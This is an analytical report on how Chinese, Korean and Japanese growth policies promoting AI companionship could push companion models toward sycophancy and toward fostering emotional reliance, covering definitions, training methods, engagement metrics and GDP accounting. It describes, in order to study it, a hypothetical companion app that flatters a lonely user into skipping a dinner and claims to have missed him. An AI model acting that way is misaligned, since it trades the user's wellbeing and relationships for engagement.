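# When national growth policy promotes emotional reliance on AI: effects on model character and sycophancy

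## What do emotional reliance, engagement and sycophancy mean?

AI companionship is the use of conversational AI for friendship, comfort or romance. Some people use a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI, which mainly offers ongoing emotional conversation with an AI character. Others use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way, or keep a companion robot, often shaped like a doll or a pet. A few governments now treat AI companionship as an industry worth expanding. The clearest example is China, whose policy texts list emotional companionship among the uses of AI that should raise consumer spending. The industry grows when people use its products more, and the pressure to increase use may change the character of the AI models, especially their tendency to flatter.

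A man who has moved to a new city might talk to a companion app most evenings. A friend has invited him to dinner on Friday. At six that evening, he writes to the app that he is tired and never knows what to say at these things, and asks whether he should skip the dinner and stay in to talk. The app could sympathise, remind him that last week he said he missed this friend, suggest going for an hour, and invite him to describe the evening afterwards. Or it could tell him that he has earned a quiet night, that he owes nobody an explanation, and that its character has been looking forward to talking to him all day.

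Both replies are kind in tone. The one that sends him to dinner ends the conversation in a few minutes, while the one that keeps him home could fill three hours. He may be ill and right to stay home, so a good reply would check before advising him. A reply that serves his interests can also increase the app's usage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people. The reply says that the model should add to what the user gets from people, not replace it, and then asks what makes these conversations feel easier, which keeps the user talking. The dinner is a harder case because he can't spend the same evening both at dinner and talking to the app.

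### Comfort, attachment, reliance and compulsion

Four different things can be going on when a person talks to an AI every evening, and public discussion tends to run them together.

The mildest form of emotional reliance is using AI for comfort. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) call this "affective use" in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They use the term for turning to a chatbot for support, to manage a mood or to express feelings, rather than for information or help with a task. The term describes why someone uses a chatbot and doesn't imply harm. It would include someone who complains to a chatbot about work and then calls his sister.

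Attachment is an emotional bond with the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, grades it on four levels, from none to severe. A mildly attached user looks forward to chatting with the AI and has begun to think of it as a sort of friend, but still has an intact sense of self. A moderately attached user prefers the AI to friends for emotional support. A severely attached user can no longer tell their own thoughts from the AI's, or feels worthless without its approval.

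Emotional reliance means depending on an AI for comfort or closeness so much that it harms a person's wellbeing, other relationships or daily life. OpenAI's published description similarly separates healthy engagement from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", wellbeing or obligations. Because the definition requires harm, no amount of affection or time spent is enough by itself. Sharma and colleagues grade reliance on a separate scale from attachment and propose a practical test: "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" They record no dependency if the user copes normally, however long or intimate the conversations have been.

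Even with that test, the boundary is hard to apply consistently. One worked example in the guidelines is an anxious user who has talked to the AI three or four times a week for six months. He also sees a therapist and has a supportive partner, and when the AI is down he texts the partner or does breathing exercises, which takes longer but works. The example counts as moderate reliance, even though elsewhere in the guidelines extended emotional use alongside other support is not dependency if the person still functions.

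Studies also define these terms differently. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "emotional reliance" neutrally, for any use of AI for emotional support, and reserves "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. It treats harm as a separate question rather than as part of the definition. A figure for "emotional reliance" in this sense would therefore include many people whom OpenAI would class as healthy users.

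*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines compulsive use, which it calls "problematic AI use", as engagement that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The signs, drawn from research on gaming and internet use, are preoccupation, distress without access, a need for increasing use, and loss of interest in other things. Heavy use alone does not qualify, since a person may choose to use a chatbot all day and still be able to stop.

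Emotional reliance and compulsive use can occur separately. A user might keep strictly to one hour a night with a companion chatbot and still have given up every friend for it. Another might be unable to stop playing through adventure stories with a chatbot but want no comfort from it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) has separate types for escapist roleplay, companions and compulsive information-seeking. It acknowledges that "AI chatbot addiction" has no agreed definition and that critics doubt there is enough evidence of real impairment to justify the term. In *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (2026), Xin, Shen and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai combine several of these ideas. They describe emotional dependence as a dysfunctional attachment in which the user keeps investing time, knows that it harms his mental health, and finds it difficult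 to stop. This definition is much narrower than OpenAI's because it excludes a contented user who has dropped his friends.

### How researchers measure reliance

Most studies rely on self-reports. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the companion paper to Phang and colleagues' work, measures emotional dependence with five statements that respondents rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available", and another describes unbearable emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant. A separate list of eleven statements measures compulsive use, covering matters such as lost sleep and hiding the extent of one's use from family.

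These lists overlap. Suh and colleagues dropped two of the eleven statements, about irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because dependence questions in the same survey already covered them. If a study keeps both lists whole, dependence and compulsive use may correlate partly because the survey asks nearly the same questions twice. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) describes the instruments as covering attitudes and use as well as dependence. They also use self-report, and a person who relies heavily on a companion may not see it that way or may not want to admit it.

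The alternative is to analyze the conversations themselves, usually with a second language model. Phang and colleagues wrote 25 short prompts for this. Five of them check a whole conversation for a broad theme such as loneliness or possible dependence. If one of these detects its theme, narrower prompts check for particular signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. The method is cheap, and no person has to read users' conversations. But in the basic version a single positive message flags the entire conversation, so long conversations produce more false alarms.

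Nguyen and colleagues divided emotional reliance more finely, into 14 behaviours that a reader can find in a transcript. These include seeking comfort from the AI, letting it settle emotional judgments, and claiming that only it can meet one's needs. Human coders labelled the conversations, and the researchers then tested whether language models could find the same behaviours. The models failed on two, compulsive returning and having no need to talk to others. The coders had found only one instance of the first and five of the second, so it is unclear whether these behaviours are hard to detect or just rare in what people type.

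I suspect the deeper trouble is that the harm mostly happens somewhere else.

A transcript of the Friday conversation includes the man's question and the app's answer, but not whether he went to the dinner or whether the friend ever invited him again, unless he mentions it later. Experts also sometimes disagree about how to judge a reply. When OpenAI had clinicians judge replies in sensitive conversations, including ones about emotional reliance, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

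### Sycophancy and warmth

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people to get something out of them. Nearly all the dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mention that motive. Definitions for AI omit it and concern only the reply. A model is sycophantic if it tends to agree with, praise or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn this into a rule with three conditions, all of which must hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of himself; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the reply less honest or less well reasoned, for instance because it leaves a doubtful premise unchallenged or omits an important alternative. The reply that keeps the man home meets all three conditions, because he hinted that he wanted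 to stay in, and the reply endorsed the hint and left out the friend he had said he missed.

The character's claim to have been looking forward to him all day falls outside the rule, though, because it plays on his sense of obligation rather than affirming something he believes. An app can keep users by methods other than flattery, and a test for sycophancy alone would miss those methods.

Sycophancy takes two main forms. In the simpler form, the model agrees with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who asserts that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that agrees. This counts as sycophancy only if the model correctly answers 6 when the user gives no opinion, because otherwise the model may just be bad at subtraction.

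The other form is validation of a person's feelings or conduct, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) call social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. It can occur even when the model contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the model answers that he did what was right for him, it disagrees with him but tells him what he hoped to hear. Such replies can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so a single reply seldom proves much, and researchers usually compare many replies with what human advisers said in similar cases. This form matters most for companions, because their users talk about their lives far more than they ask questions with checkable answers.

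Some studies define sycophancy more broadly than others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines it as actively affirming the user's views and reasoning, whether or not those views are mistaken. Results about sycophancy in this sense may not apply to sycophancy as Li and colleagues define it. The study usefully gave its agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone.

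Warmth is a matter of tone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer good intentions, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. This definition doesn't require agreement. The reply that sends the man to dinner is warm, and a curt "yes, you're right" can be sycophantic. By Li and colleagues' rule, politeness and empathy alone never amount to sycophancy. Warmth also differs from reliance, which describes what has happened in a person's life rather than the model's output. Whether training a model for warmth tends to make it more sycophantic is a separate, empirical question.

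### Where a model's character comes from

A model's character is the set of stable traits it shows across conversations, such as warmth, candour and willingness to disagree. Developers shape it in several steps.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At each point the network predicts the next fragment of text, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more probable. The resulting model can continue a love letter or a tax form equally well, and has no settled character.

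The next stage is fine-tuning on examples, in which the developer assembles conversations whose replies have the desired qualities and trains the model to produce similar replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) describe doing this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the paper on warmth. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, rewrote each of the model's replies to be warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models on the result. Commercial developers do much the same and call it character training, though they publish little about it.

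The developer then trains the chat model against a reward model. People look at two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to score any reply by how much people would probably like it. The chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chat model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. Developers also use examples generated from written principles, so human choices are not the only influence. But most of the human choices record short-term preferences, which Sharma and colleagues identify as a weakness. Someone comparing the two dinner replies would judge them within a minute or so, before anyone could know how the evening turned out.

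The last of these is the system prompt, text that the company running the product places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company can use it to give the character a name and a past, and to instruct the model to be affectionate or to encourage users to see their friends. The system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can rewrite it in an afternoon and run hundreds of characters on one model. A small companion app company that rents its model from a large developer may control little else, and its product keeps whatever habits the model learned in training.

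### What the apps count

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies track it with a few standard measures. Daily active users are the distinct people, in practice usually accounts, who use the product on a given day, and monthly active users are those who use it at least once in a month. Stickiness is the ratio of daily to monthly users. An app with 200,000 daily and one million monthly users has a stickiness of 20 per cent, which means the average monthly user uses it on about six days in thirty. Session length is the time from opening the app to leaving it. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product after a given time. If 1,000 people sign up on 1 March and 150 of them open the app on 31 March, its thirty-day retention is 15 per cent.

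The choice of reply on Friday affects some of these numbers more than others. The man counts as one daily active user under either reply, because he opened the app at six. The session lasts three hours with the reply that keeps him home and a few minutes with the other. Retention could go either way, because he might come back on Saturday to describe the dinner, or the friend might gradually take over his evenings. Xin and colleagues name longer sessions, greater stickiness and more paying users as the commercial aims of companion apps, and the reply that keeps him home serves at least the first of these.

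None of the engagement figures distinguishes reliance from ordinary enjoyment. A woman who chats for an hour each night after seeing her friends produces the same data as one who does so because she has stopped seeing them. Engagement is a proxy, something measured in place of the actual goal, which is presumably that the app makes people better off.

The same is true of a government with a growth target, meaning a product, sector or quantity that its economic policy sets out to expand. Officials can promote AI companionship without wanting anyone to depend on it, and can even forbid companies to encourage dependence. But if officials measure success by use or spending, and reliant people use and spend more, their reliance helps to meet the target. The policy then rewards reliance without seeking it if companies or officials benefit when use or spending rises.

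## Which governments promote emotional companionship as a source of growth?

China's government has been the most explicit about wanting people to spend money on emotional companionship. South Korea and Japan promote care technology, and companionship is only part of that. None of the three governments has set out to make its citizens emotionally reliant on AI.

The evidence for China comes from two documents. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus Opinions in August 2025, and the Ministry of Commerce and seven other departments issued the AI Plus Consumption Opinions in June 2026. Companionship takes up only a few lines of each. The documents also cover many other subjects, including crop breeding, hotel check-in machines and parcel lockers.

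### The AI Plus Opinions

The AI Plus Opinions appeared in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). In them, the State Council tells provincial governments and ministries to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public administration and international cooperation. Opinions of this kind are instructions to officials, not statutes, and no court can fine a company for ignoring them.

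Companionship comes up in two of the six fields. Under consumption, the State Council wants faster development of "AI-native" applications, meaning ones that depend on AI from the start. Its two examples are applications that make people more efficient and applications that keep them company. Shortly afterwards, it lists new kinds of spending for officials to encourage, including "cognitive and emotional consumption".

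The State Council doesn't define "emotional consumption". Chinese writers on the subject use such phrases to mean paying for how something makes one feel, so a film or a plush toy could qualify as easily as a companion app subscription. The term is broader than AI companionship, but companion applications appear in the same paragraph, which strongly suggests a connection.

The other passage, on people's livelihoods, has a different tone. The State Council wants AI to help in "weaving interpersonal relationships, providing emotional comfort and companionship", and in caring for old people, children and disabled people. It says it hopes for a "warmer smart society". By this standard, the policy has worked if a companion robot makes a lonely widower feel better, regardless of how much he paid for it.

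This passage also puts relationships between people first. A companion app that gradually separates someone from his friends would fail by that standard, even if it did very well as a consumer product. Encouraging the man to go to dinner on Friday fits the livelihoods passage better, while a reply that keeps him home may fit the consumption passage better, at least if he pays for his time on the app. The State Council doesn't rank the two aims, and an official who wanted to promote companion apps could cite either.

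### What the 70 per cent goal counts

The numerical goals in the AI Plus Opinions concern adoption. The penetration rate of new-generation "smart terminal devices" and "intelligent agents" should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Smart terminals are devices with built-in AI, such as phones, cars, watches and robots. An agent is usually a program that can carry out tasks with some independence.

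It's unclear whether companion apps count toward the goal. In a second translation, Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, the goal covers terminals, agents "and other applications", which could include them. They might also count as agents. In *Beware of AI companionship becoming an emotional necessity*, a *Guangming Daily* essay, Liu Shuliang and Chen Xi (2026) use the Chinese word for agents, *zhinengti*, for the chat characters people create on companion apps.

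It is also unclear what the percentage refers to. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, points out that the Chinese government has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains the goal as over 70 per cent of people in China, but it could equally refer to households, companies or new devices sold. The English versions also switch between penetration, adoption and usage, and the meaning of the target depends heavily on which term is used.

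In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 720 own a phone with an AI assistant, 300 ever use the assistant, and 40 use a companion app. The town has already passed the 2027 goal if officials count ownership, but has reached 30 per cent if they count use of the assistant. The 40 companion-app users barely affect either result.

A count that rewards only installations also gives companies little reason to keep users talking. Pressure to retain users would have to come from elsewhere, such as a company's need for subscription income or a local official's interest in spending figures.

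Some China specialists doubt that the percentages are real targets. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, calls them aspirational. She treats them as signals of where the central government expects party officials and firms to put their effort, with more detailed plans coming from ministries and provinces.

Local governments do respond to such signals. The Chongqing government's *Action Plan for Promoting "AI Plus"* (2025) brought the 70 per cent goal forward to 2026 and set a goal of more than 80 per cent for 2027. Officials can therefore compete to raise a figure even when it is undefined, but they won't necessarily do so by spreading companions, since selling more AI phones would raise it more easily.

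The central government also planned to fund the goals. Three days after publication, Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reported a briefing by the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body. An official listed promoting the use of AI products among the public as a task for government-led investment. The commission promised more policy tools and financial support, and much of this for consumer products came the following June.

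### The AI Plus Consumption Opinions

The Ministry of Commerce (2026) signed the AI Plus Consumption Opinions together with the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the ministries of education, industry and information technology, civil affairs, housing, and culture and tourism. The ministry released the document, dated 9 June, on 18 June. The Ministry of Civil Affairs oversees services for older people. The Cyberspace Administration regulates online services and drafted the Interim Measures, the rules on human-like AI that forbid companies from inducing dependence.

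The departments say in the first sentence that they aim to cultivate new points of growth in consumption. The second of their 17 measures is about increasing sales of AI robots. It calls for faster demonstration and use of care robots, companion robots and AI life assistants, above all for old people and children. The departments want these products to get better at emotional companionship, which they list first, and at monitoring health, helping people move about, and housework.

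This is the only place where the document mentions emotional companionship. It doesn't name companion apps, which the State Council had singled out ten months earlier, although a line supporting new uses for agents might include them. In the Ministry of Commerce's own explanation of the policy (2026), an official goes through the 17 measures and mentions robots and elder care but not companionship. It is fair to say that the Chinese government promotes AI companionship, but it would be misleading to call it the centre of the policy.

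The financial support is mostly for purchases. The departments ask officials to make good use of existing funds and encourage local governments to design their own subsidies within the national trade-in programme. That programme pays part of the price when people replace old goods, and it also covers some purchases of new digital products. The local subsidies should focus on the smart terminals named in the AI Plus Opinions, which include intelligent robots. A city could therefore subsidise a companion robot under this policy, but a monthly app subscription would be harder to include.

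The departments also want to help buyers with credit by using an existing scheme in which the government pays part of the interest on consumer loans, and they want the national AI industry investment fund to support the sector.

Suppose a city pays 300 yuan towards a companion robot that costs 2,000. The subsidy is the same whether the owner talks to the robot every night or puts it in a cupboard in the second week. A purchase subsidy encourages companies to make robots that people want to buy, which may well mean charming ones, but it pays nothing extra for keeping the owner attached.

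The departments also encourage companies to rent out AI products or offer them on trial in public places, including care homes, which could create a different incentive. A company that rents out a robot stops earning rent when the customer returns it, so it has a continuing reason to make the robot hard to give up. The same applies to a company that sells a robot cheaply and charges a subscription for its conversations.

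The departments also want to test elder-care robots in homes, neighbourhoods and institutions, and to improve them during the trials. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) and the Ministry of Civil Affairs had already invited applications for such trials. Applicants had to design for the risk of functional failure, electrical and mechanical faults, problems in human-machine interaction, unsafe batteries and loss of private data, and had to file a report every two months during the trial. The listed risks mainly concern injury and data leaks. Emotional reliance is not named, and would be covered only if "interaction" or the closing phrase "and other risks" were read to include it.

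Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* (2026) describes the whole document as a policy for creating demand, a companion to the earlier plan for expanding what AI can do. The newsletter compares the document's policy tools with those China used for electric cars and consumer electronics. It also notes that officials hope more consumption will lead to better AI, because products in daily use bring in revenue and data that companies can use to improve the next version.

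Such data might show how an electric car's battery behaves in winter, and for a companion robot they would include what keeps a lonely person talking. A developer could use that to make the robot more helpful or more flattering, and the policy does not specify which improvement is intended.

The last of the 17 measures, on safety, covers the security of networks, data and content, the protection of consumers' information, and the control of algorithms and fraud. The departments don't mention emotional dependence. This gap is less serious than it looks because the Interim Measures came into force five weeks later. Geopolitechs suggests that the short treatment of governance reflects the document's function rather than a change in regulatory priorities, which seems right. Still, officials who promote companion robots would have to look outside the document for a warning about dependence.

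### A state institute's advice on buying habits

Chinese research institutes have gone further than the ministries in treating emotional companionship as a market. CCID, an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a short paper, *AI terminals speed up, and emotional companionship products light up a new track*, in September 2025, between the two policies. The paper divides the products into apps and physical devices, and their functions into emotional interaction, role-play and psychological support. It presents them as a new area of growth, with demand from lonely old people, young people looking for emotional support and parents who want help with childcare.

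Its final recommendation, the most important here, is that companies and public bodies increase publicity, encourage consumers to try and buy emotional companionship products, and cultivate their "awareness and consumption habits".

The paper doesn't discuss the difference between habitually buying a companion product and needing it. For a toy, a consumption habit might mean buying the new model every other year, as people do with phones. For an app with a monthly fee, a consumption habit is hard to separate from a habit of use, and a person who uses a companion every day out of habit is at least closer to reliance than someone who uses one occasionally.

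The researchers do warn against making products so human that they become a psychological substitute, presumably for other people, and they want the government to study the ethics of emotional companionship in advance. They also concede that users have not yet tested these products over a long period. They take this as a sign that the market needs more cultivation, though it could also be a reason to wait for results before encouraging people to form habits.

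The paper has no legal force. It was written by researchers who advise the government and the industry, neither of which has to follow their advice. The AI Plus Consumption Opinions, issued nine months later, included the general idea of letting people try AI products in public places but did not repeat the line about habits. The paper is good evidence of how some state researchers think about the market but weak evidence of what the government has decided.

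### The "emotion economy" in the state press

Four days after the Ministry of Commerce released its policy, *Guangming Daily*, a national newspaper of the Communist Party, ran two pieces on AI and emotional spending. One was *AI becomes a new variable in the "emotion economy"* (2026), an opinion article by Li Fan, an economist at Shenzhen University. It describes an economy in which people buy things for pleasure, company and psychological comfort, and calls it one of the key engines for upgrading spending on services.

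Li thinks AI changes this economy by making the effect of emotional products last. A film or a day out lifts people's mood only briefly, while an AI toy or character can respond to them every day. Li also sees the market widening beyond young hobbyists to children, stressed employees and older people. In Li's view, AI products could also help the state by detecting emotional needs that neighbourhood workers would otherwise miss, and by helping policymakers better judge whether public services make people feel supported.

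Li also warns that AI should help people rather than replace them, and asks companies to build "moderate" values into their products so that users avoid emotional dependence. He gives less guidance on how a company should manage this. The growth he describes comes from turning occasional use into daily use, so a company that followed his advice on moderation would sometimes have to turn down business.

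The other piece that day was a news feature, *AI companionship is "hot", but is it reliable?* (2026). It opens with a student who had bought six AI companion products in a year for more than 7,000 yuan and said they made him calmer when he was alone. Ai Qi, a lecturer in journalism at Shandong Normal University, said companion products are commercially appealing because they retain users better than AI tools do, are used more often, convert users to paid subscriptions more steadily, and collect emotional data that can help predict what people will do.

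Ai was describing a business advantage, but the same figures would also appear if users were becoming reliant.

The feature also contains evidence that many of the products don't hold people's attention. A technology blogger who buys many AI toys estimated that more than half are substandard, and said that a badly made one can go unused within hours of being unboxed. Other buyers complained that most toys only answer when spoken to, which makes it hard to stay emotionally invested. These are a few customers' opinions and not a survey, but they suggest that putting a language model in a plush toy isn't always enough to create dependence.

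The sales forecasts are also uncertain. *Guangming Daily* cited a forecast that the world market for AI toys would pass 100 billion yuan (about 14 billion dollars) by 2030, while the CCID paper had cited 58 billion dollars for the same year. The gap suggests that the forecasters counted different products, and a government that wanted to promote this industry would first have to decide which products belong to it.

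By November the newspaper was giving more space to concerns about companion apps. Liu and Chen, who teach at the Communication University of China, accept that the apps can ease loneliness and offer a place to talk without being judged. But they write that the apps have almost become an emotional necessity for heavy users. They compare a companion platform to a flawless mirror that reflects what the user wants, and say that people come to rely less on another being than on a certainty they can control completely. They worry most about teenagers and argue that the technology's purpose should be to help people take part in real social life.

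There is little evidence that the move from Li's article to Liu and Chen's reflects a change in the official line. All three are academics writing under their own names, and Li had also warned about dependence in June. The Interim Measures came into force between the two articles, which gave the newspaper a reason to return to the subject. None of these articles is law or policy, but they show that Chinese writers can discuss the conflict openly in the party's press, and that someone promoting the emotion economy there feels obliged to mention dependence.

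### Care technology in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's planned AI welfare and care roadmap treats care technology as a growth engine. The government hopes the technology will create an industry as well as help with an ageing population. Care technology is a broad category that includes fall sensors, lifting equipment and software that telephones old people to check on them, along with the doll-shaped companion robots that local governments give to some who live alone.

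When a local government supplies the robot, the user often doesn't pay for it, so the manufacturer has to satisfy an official. This could weaken the incentive to make the robot flatter its user, since a lonely user who isn't paying can't be persuaded to buy an upgrade. But the incentive could remain unchanged if the official decides whether to renew the contract based on how often people talk to their robots.

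Japan's AI Robotics Strategy sets goals for 2040 in 18 fields, including elder care. Japanese policy on elder-care robots has mostly focused on physical work. The economy and health ministries' joint list of priority care technologies mostly covers lifting people, walking, using the toilet, bathing, monitoring and making work easier for staff. A company that makes lifting machines has no commercial reason to make them flatter users. The list also includes communication, in the same category as monitoring, so companionship is part of the policy but not its main purpose.

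The Japanese government also raises the problem of excessive dependence on AI in its second AI Basic Plan, its general programme for the technology. This concern could cover people who lose skills because they leave everything to AI, as well as people who rely on it emotionally. Still, the warning is in the government's main plan for AI, whereas the Chinese government put its clearest warning about dependence in a separate regulation.

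### How close any government comes to seeking reliance

China's two Opinions name companionship itself as an area of growth, and the second also promotes care robots. South Korea and Japan instead promote care technology as an industry, with companionship as one of its uses. No text from any of the three governments makes reliance itself a goal.

A policy that aimed at emotional reliance would be fairly easy to recognise. It might set a target for the hours people spend with AI companions, or for the share of adults who turn to AI before family, or it might pay companies according to how few users leave. China's goals instead count terminals, agents and other applications, and its subsidies depend on purchases. The government probably doesn't want reliance secretly either, since it has forbidden companies to induce dependence and would have little reason to draw attention to a problem it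 wanted more of. A more plausible worry is that it is indifferent, or hasn't noticed that one department's aims make another's harder to achieve.

The closest approach is the *"AI Plus Consumption" Development Research Report* (2026) from another research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The report appeared in July, a month after the Ministry of Commerce's policy, and already lists companionship as a new type of service spending. It divides the history of AI and consumption into three stages and places China in the second, in which AI changes products such as phones and household appliances.

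In the third stage, the report predicts, people will form deep emotional bonds with their AI agents. A personal agent would learn its owner's habits and values over a long period, recognise how he is feeling and answer with empathy. People would look less for goods and more for emotional recognition and company. The agent could also treat almost anything its owner did as a sign that he might want to buy something. In one example, a wristband detects a rise in the stress hormone cortisol and automatically starts a stress-relief service.

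This is a forecast rather than a target, and the report is not binding. The bond is also one of attachment, which does not necessarily become reliance. But the report approvingly describes the bond as part of a more advanced stage of consumption, and a company could easily quote that passage to investors.

The same paper also recommends ethical rules for emotional companionship, an ethics review before companies launch high-risk services, and a ban on using technology to manipulate people's emotions or push them into spending too much. Such a ban would be hard to apply to the wristband. If the service calms the owner when he is stressed, it has helped him. If he now pays for it every time he feels tense and has stopped doing anything else about the stress, he may have become reliant, but he would also generate more sales than in the first case.

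## What exactly would be counted as output?

A government that wants AI companionship to add to growth presumably wants it to add to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. For a companion app, GDP mostly counts what people pay. It leaves out nearly all free use and doesn't measure how long people talk to the app. But Chinese officials also publish other figures, some of which rise with use even when nobody pays more.

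### How a companion app enters GDP

Statisticians follow an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which the United Nations revised in 2025. The UN Economic and Social Council noted in *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) that the revision covers digitalisation and links the accounts more closely to measures of wellbeing. Countries adapt the rules and usually take years to adopt a new version, so China's published GDP may not follow this one yet.

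Suppose a user in China pays 30 yuan a month for a Chinese companion app. All 30 yuan count as household consumption of a service, and so does anything he spends on virtual gifts for the character. If he buys a companion robot, the price counts as household consumption of a good. If the city buys the robot and gives it to him, the spending counts as government consumption. A subscription sold to someone in another country is an export.

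He probably pays through an app store. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a late draft of the rulebook's chapter on digital products, treats the store as selling its services to the app company. If the store keeps 9 of the 30 yuan, statisticians record a sale of 30 to the user and a purchase of 9 by the app company. GDP still rises by 30 yuan rather than 39, because statisticians subtract what companies buy from one another. If the store operates from abroad, the 9 yuan is an import and GDP rises by only 21.

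The same arithmetic applies to the AI model. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of one. Say the app company spends 5 yuan a month on tokens for this user. If he starts talking twice as long on the same subscription, the company pays 10 yuan and the model's developer earns more. GDP doesn't change, provided the developer is also Chinese, because the user still pays 30 yuan.

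Many users pay nothing. Their use enters GDP indirectly, because paying subscribers cover the cost of the free version, or advertisers cover it and pass it on in the prices of their own products. But the free users' own consumption isn't counted. The standard rules treat the company as the user of its free service, because it needs the service to gather an audience or data, and they treat any comfort people get from the conversations as a side effect.

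Free conversations might also enter GDP as investment. A company that collects data to use in production is building an asset, which statisticians usually value at its production cost. The United Nations allows that cost to include free services for users who create content. A company that stores conversations to train its next model could therefore add to measured investment, and longer conversations could add more because they cost more to supply. It is unclear whether statistical offices will apply the rule to chat logs.

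An official who cared only about total GDP would rather the man went out on Friday than stayed at home. If he spends 150 yuan at a restaurant, GDP rises by roughly that much, whereas an evening with an app he already subscribes to adds nothing. But if the official watches a narrower figure, such as spending on AI or use of AI, the incentive changes because that figure doesn't include the lost restaurant bill.

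### Putting a value on free use

The United Nations encourages countries to publish an optional extra account for free digital services. It considers valuing these services by what they cost to supply, what users think they are worth, what users think their privacy is worth, or what the company gains from users' attention and data. It prefers supply cost, which is the easiest to estimate and fits the way the national accounts value data. This method is awkward for companion apps because a service that keeps people talking costs more to run, so it would count as more output even if the extra conversation didn't benefit them.

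Some economists try to measure the benefit itself. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues propose supplementing GDP with the value of free goods, measured by how much people would have to be paid to give them up. They estimate that counting Facebook this way adds between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in American welfare. They reject advertising revenue as a substitute because advertisers pay for views, regardless of how much each viewer benefits.

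Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI chatbots. In March 2026 they offered each of about 1,900 American users a hypothetical sum, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who accepted each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year. The median was about $11, so a minority who value the tools highly account for most of the total. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026.

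These figures cover all AI tools, which people mostly use for information and practical help. The method has a serious weakness when applied to companion apps. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high valuation, and the median regular user would want about $37 a month more than the median infrequent user. A man who has dropped his friends and has only the app left would presumably want a lot of money to give it up for a month, so his reliance would look like a large benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for harms such as "digital addiction".

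The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity* describes research that takes another approach, treating free content as barter between companies and their users. Counting this content would have added an estimated 0.22 percentage points a year to American GDP growth between 2022 and 2025. This approach too measures production, and the figure would rise whether or not the content did people any good.

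### What Chinese officials publish

There is no published method for measuring the adoption goals in the AI Plus Opinions, but officials do publish adoption rates for parts of the economy. *Toward a smart economy* (Ma, 2026) cites industry ministry data showing that over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were using AI by the end of 2025. It also reports that companies have unveiled more than 300 models of humanoid robot, but this figure does not measure how many robots people have at home.

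Sales figures are also too broad to separate out AI companionship. In August 2026 the director of the National Institute of Data Development put China's "data industry" at 6.78 trillion yuan, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). The total includes AI application software, so it may include companion apps along with much business software.

The national accounts have no line for the "emotion economy" either, so estimates of its size depend on which products the forecaster includes, as with the two forecasts for AI toys. Forecasts for robots have the same problem. Morgan Stanley expects China to ship more than 2.6 million humanoid robots a year by 2035, but that figure would include robots built for factory work.

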